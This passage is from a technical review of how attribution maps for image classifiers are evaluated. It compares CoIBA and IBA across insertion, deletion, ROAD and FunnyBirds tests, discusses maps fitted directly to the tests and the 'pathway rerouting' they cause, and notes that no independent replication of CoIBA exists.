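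Hong and colleagues used a black fill in the deletion test and a strong blur in the insertion test, and ROAD uses a third fill. CoIBA ranked first with all three, so its lead over the listed baselines doesn't depend on a single fill.

ROAD reduces the mismatch between altered images and training images but does not remove it, because a photograph with 80% of its pixels interpolated is still unlike the training images. *H-Sets* (2026) chose ROAD over insertion and deletion because it produces fewer artefacts, but a review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that ROAD scores vary between models, datasets and even stages of training.

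FunnyBirds deals with the problem best, since a bird without a beak is still a coherent picture. But it has simple classes and few parts, so a method can do well there without coping with the cluttered photographs on which CoIBA and IBA differ most in the other tests. Still, it is telling that CoIBA loses some of its advantage in the test with the most natural changes.

### Methods fitted by masking

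IBA and CoIBA search for the tokens whose signal is enough to keep the label when noise replaces the rest. Insertion, and ROAD with the least relevant pixels removed first, score maps on almost the same property, using pixels instead of tokens, so a bottleneck method optimizes something close to what these tests measure.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) give an extreme example of maps that score well on insertion but badly on deletion. They fitted nested masks directly to the insertion curve. On ResNet-50, the resulting maps had an insertion score of 0.849, while no standard method in their comparison exceeded 0.566. The maps were fragmented, and their deletion score was the worst in the paper's table.

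To find out how the directly fitted maps scored highest, Zhang and McMillan identified the channels near the end of the network that supported the original prediction. They switched channels off one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels off. The directly fitted maps kept 82% of their score, compared with 38% to 46% for the other methods. So the directly fitted maps had mostly produced the label through features that the network didn't need for the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this "pathway rerouting".

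On DeiT-S, the same fitting method produced the requested class from an entirely black image for 99.5% of targets, although the image contained no evidence for any class. The equivalent of the channel test was less decisive on this model. With the supporting patch tokens masked, the directly fitted maps kept 45% of their score, but AttnLRP, which isn't fitted to insertion, kept 47%.

CoIBA has some of the same freedom. When its mask was fitted using the correct label, it corrected most of ViT-B's errors, so it can steer the network to an answer that the network didn't give. Unlike the extreme case, CoIBA has only 196 values to adjust, and it improves both deletion and insertion on every model. In the convolutional networks that Zhang and McMillan tested, rerouting came with poor deletion scores. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the directly fitted maps had an ordinary deletion score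 on DeiT-S. Running the token test on CoIBA's maps would be more direct, and it could also show whether IBA and CoIBA differ in how much they reroute.

Fitting a map to one version of a test doesn't guarantee success in another. Izadi and colleagues tested MDA, a method that optimises deletion and insertion for each image, on ViT-L/16. The gap between its insertion and deletion scores was only 5.1 points, against 21.4 for Grad-CAM. Perhaps their set-up differed from the one MDA was designed for. CoIBA's fit resembles the tests, which is a reason for caution about its lead but doesn't prove that the lead is an artefact.

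Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also optimises the area under the insertion and deletion curves. It evaluates its maps with two different fills and also measures the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. As more methods optimise the same scores, those scores become weaker evidence of faithfulness.

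### Whether the tests agree

Insertion and deletion often rank methods differently. In Zhang and McMillan's results for VGG-16 on ImageNet, integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. On DeiT-S, AttnLRP had the best deletion score, at 0.061 against 0.165 for the next best, but several methods beat it on insertion. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports a similar disagreement for models that outline objects, where insertion tended to favour broader maps. It therefore treats insertion as an extra diagnostic and does not rank methods by it alone.

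A map can easily score well on some popular tests without explaining anything. For example, a map equal to 1 everywhere gets a perfect result on confidence drop, one of the measures in the comparisons of M2IB and NIB, because multiplying the image by this map leaves it unchanged. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) shows that adding a penalty for complex maps doesn't fully solve the problem, because simple artificial maps can score well on both confidence drop and complexity.

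Rankings also change with the architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer* tested eight networks and found that results on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. Attention rollout gave the most consistent maps under small changes to the image but located objects poorly. One common faithfulness score, which correlates a map's values with changes in the output, barely distinguished the methods.

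CoIBA is unusually consistent, doing best on insertion, deletion and both orders of ROAD, but these four scores are closely related. IBA sometimes does best on the tests that measure something else, which are localisation and the completeness checks in FunnyBirds.

### No independent test of CoIBA so far

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no independent replication of CoIBA's results. Recent comparisons of attribution methods for vision transformers mostly leave out bottleneck methods. *DAVE* (2026) compares its method with six others, including LeGrad, AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP. Izadi and colleagues use nine baselines, and *Does Explainability Transfer* covers 13 methods. None of these three papers includes IBA or CoIBA. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* cites CoIBA as an extension of IBA but doesn't test it. *TIB* compares bottleneck methods, but only on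 CLIP and at a single layer.

Deletion and insertion scores from different papers can't be compared directly. For ViT-CX on ViT-L/16, Hong and colleagues report 19.76 for deletion and 57.38 for insertion, while Izadi and colleagues report 48.57 and 71.36. The model and the method have the same names in both papers, yet the deletion scores differ by almost 29 points, several times CoIBA's lead over any baseline on that model. Differences in the trained weights, the images or the fill could all contribute. CoIBA's deletion score of 15.40 on ViT-L/16 therefore can't be compared with the 42.67 that Izadi and colleagues report for their own method.

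A replication would take little work. Hong and colleagues have published their code, and fitting CoIBA's maps for ViT-B/16 takes only minutes. Fitting IBA's maps for the same 6,000 images at all 12 layers with four values of β would take about five hours, plus the time to run the tests.
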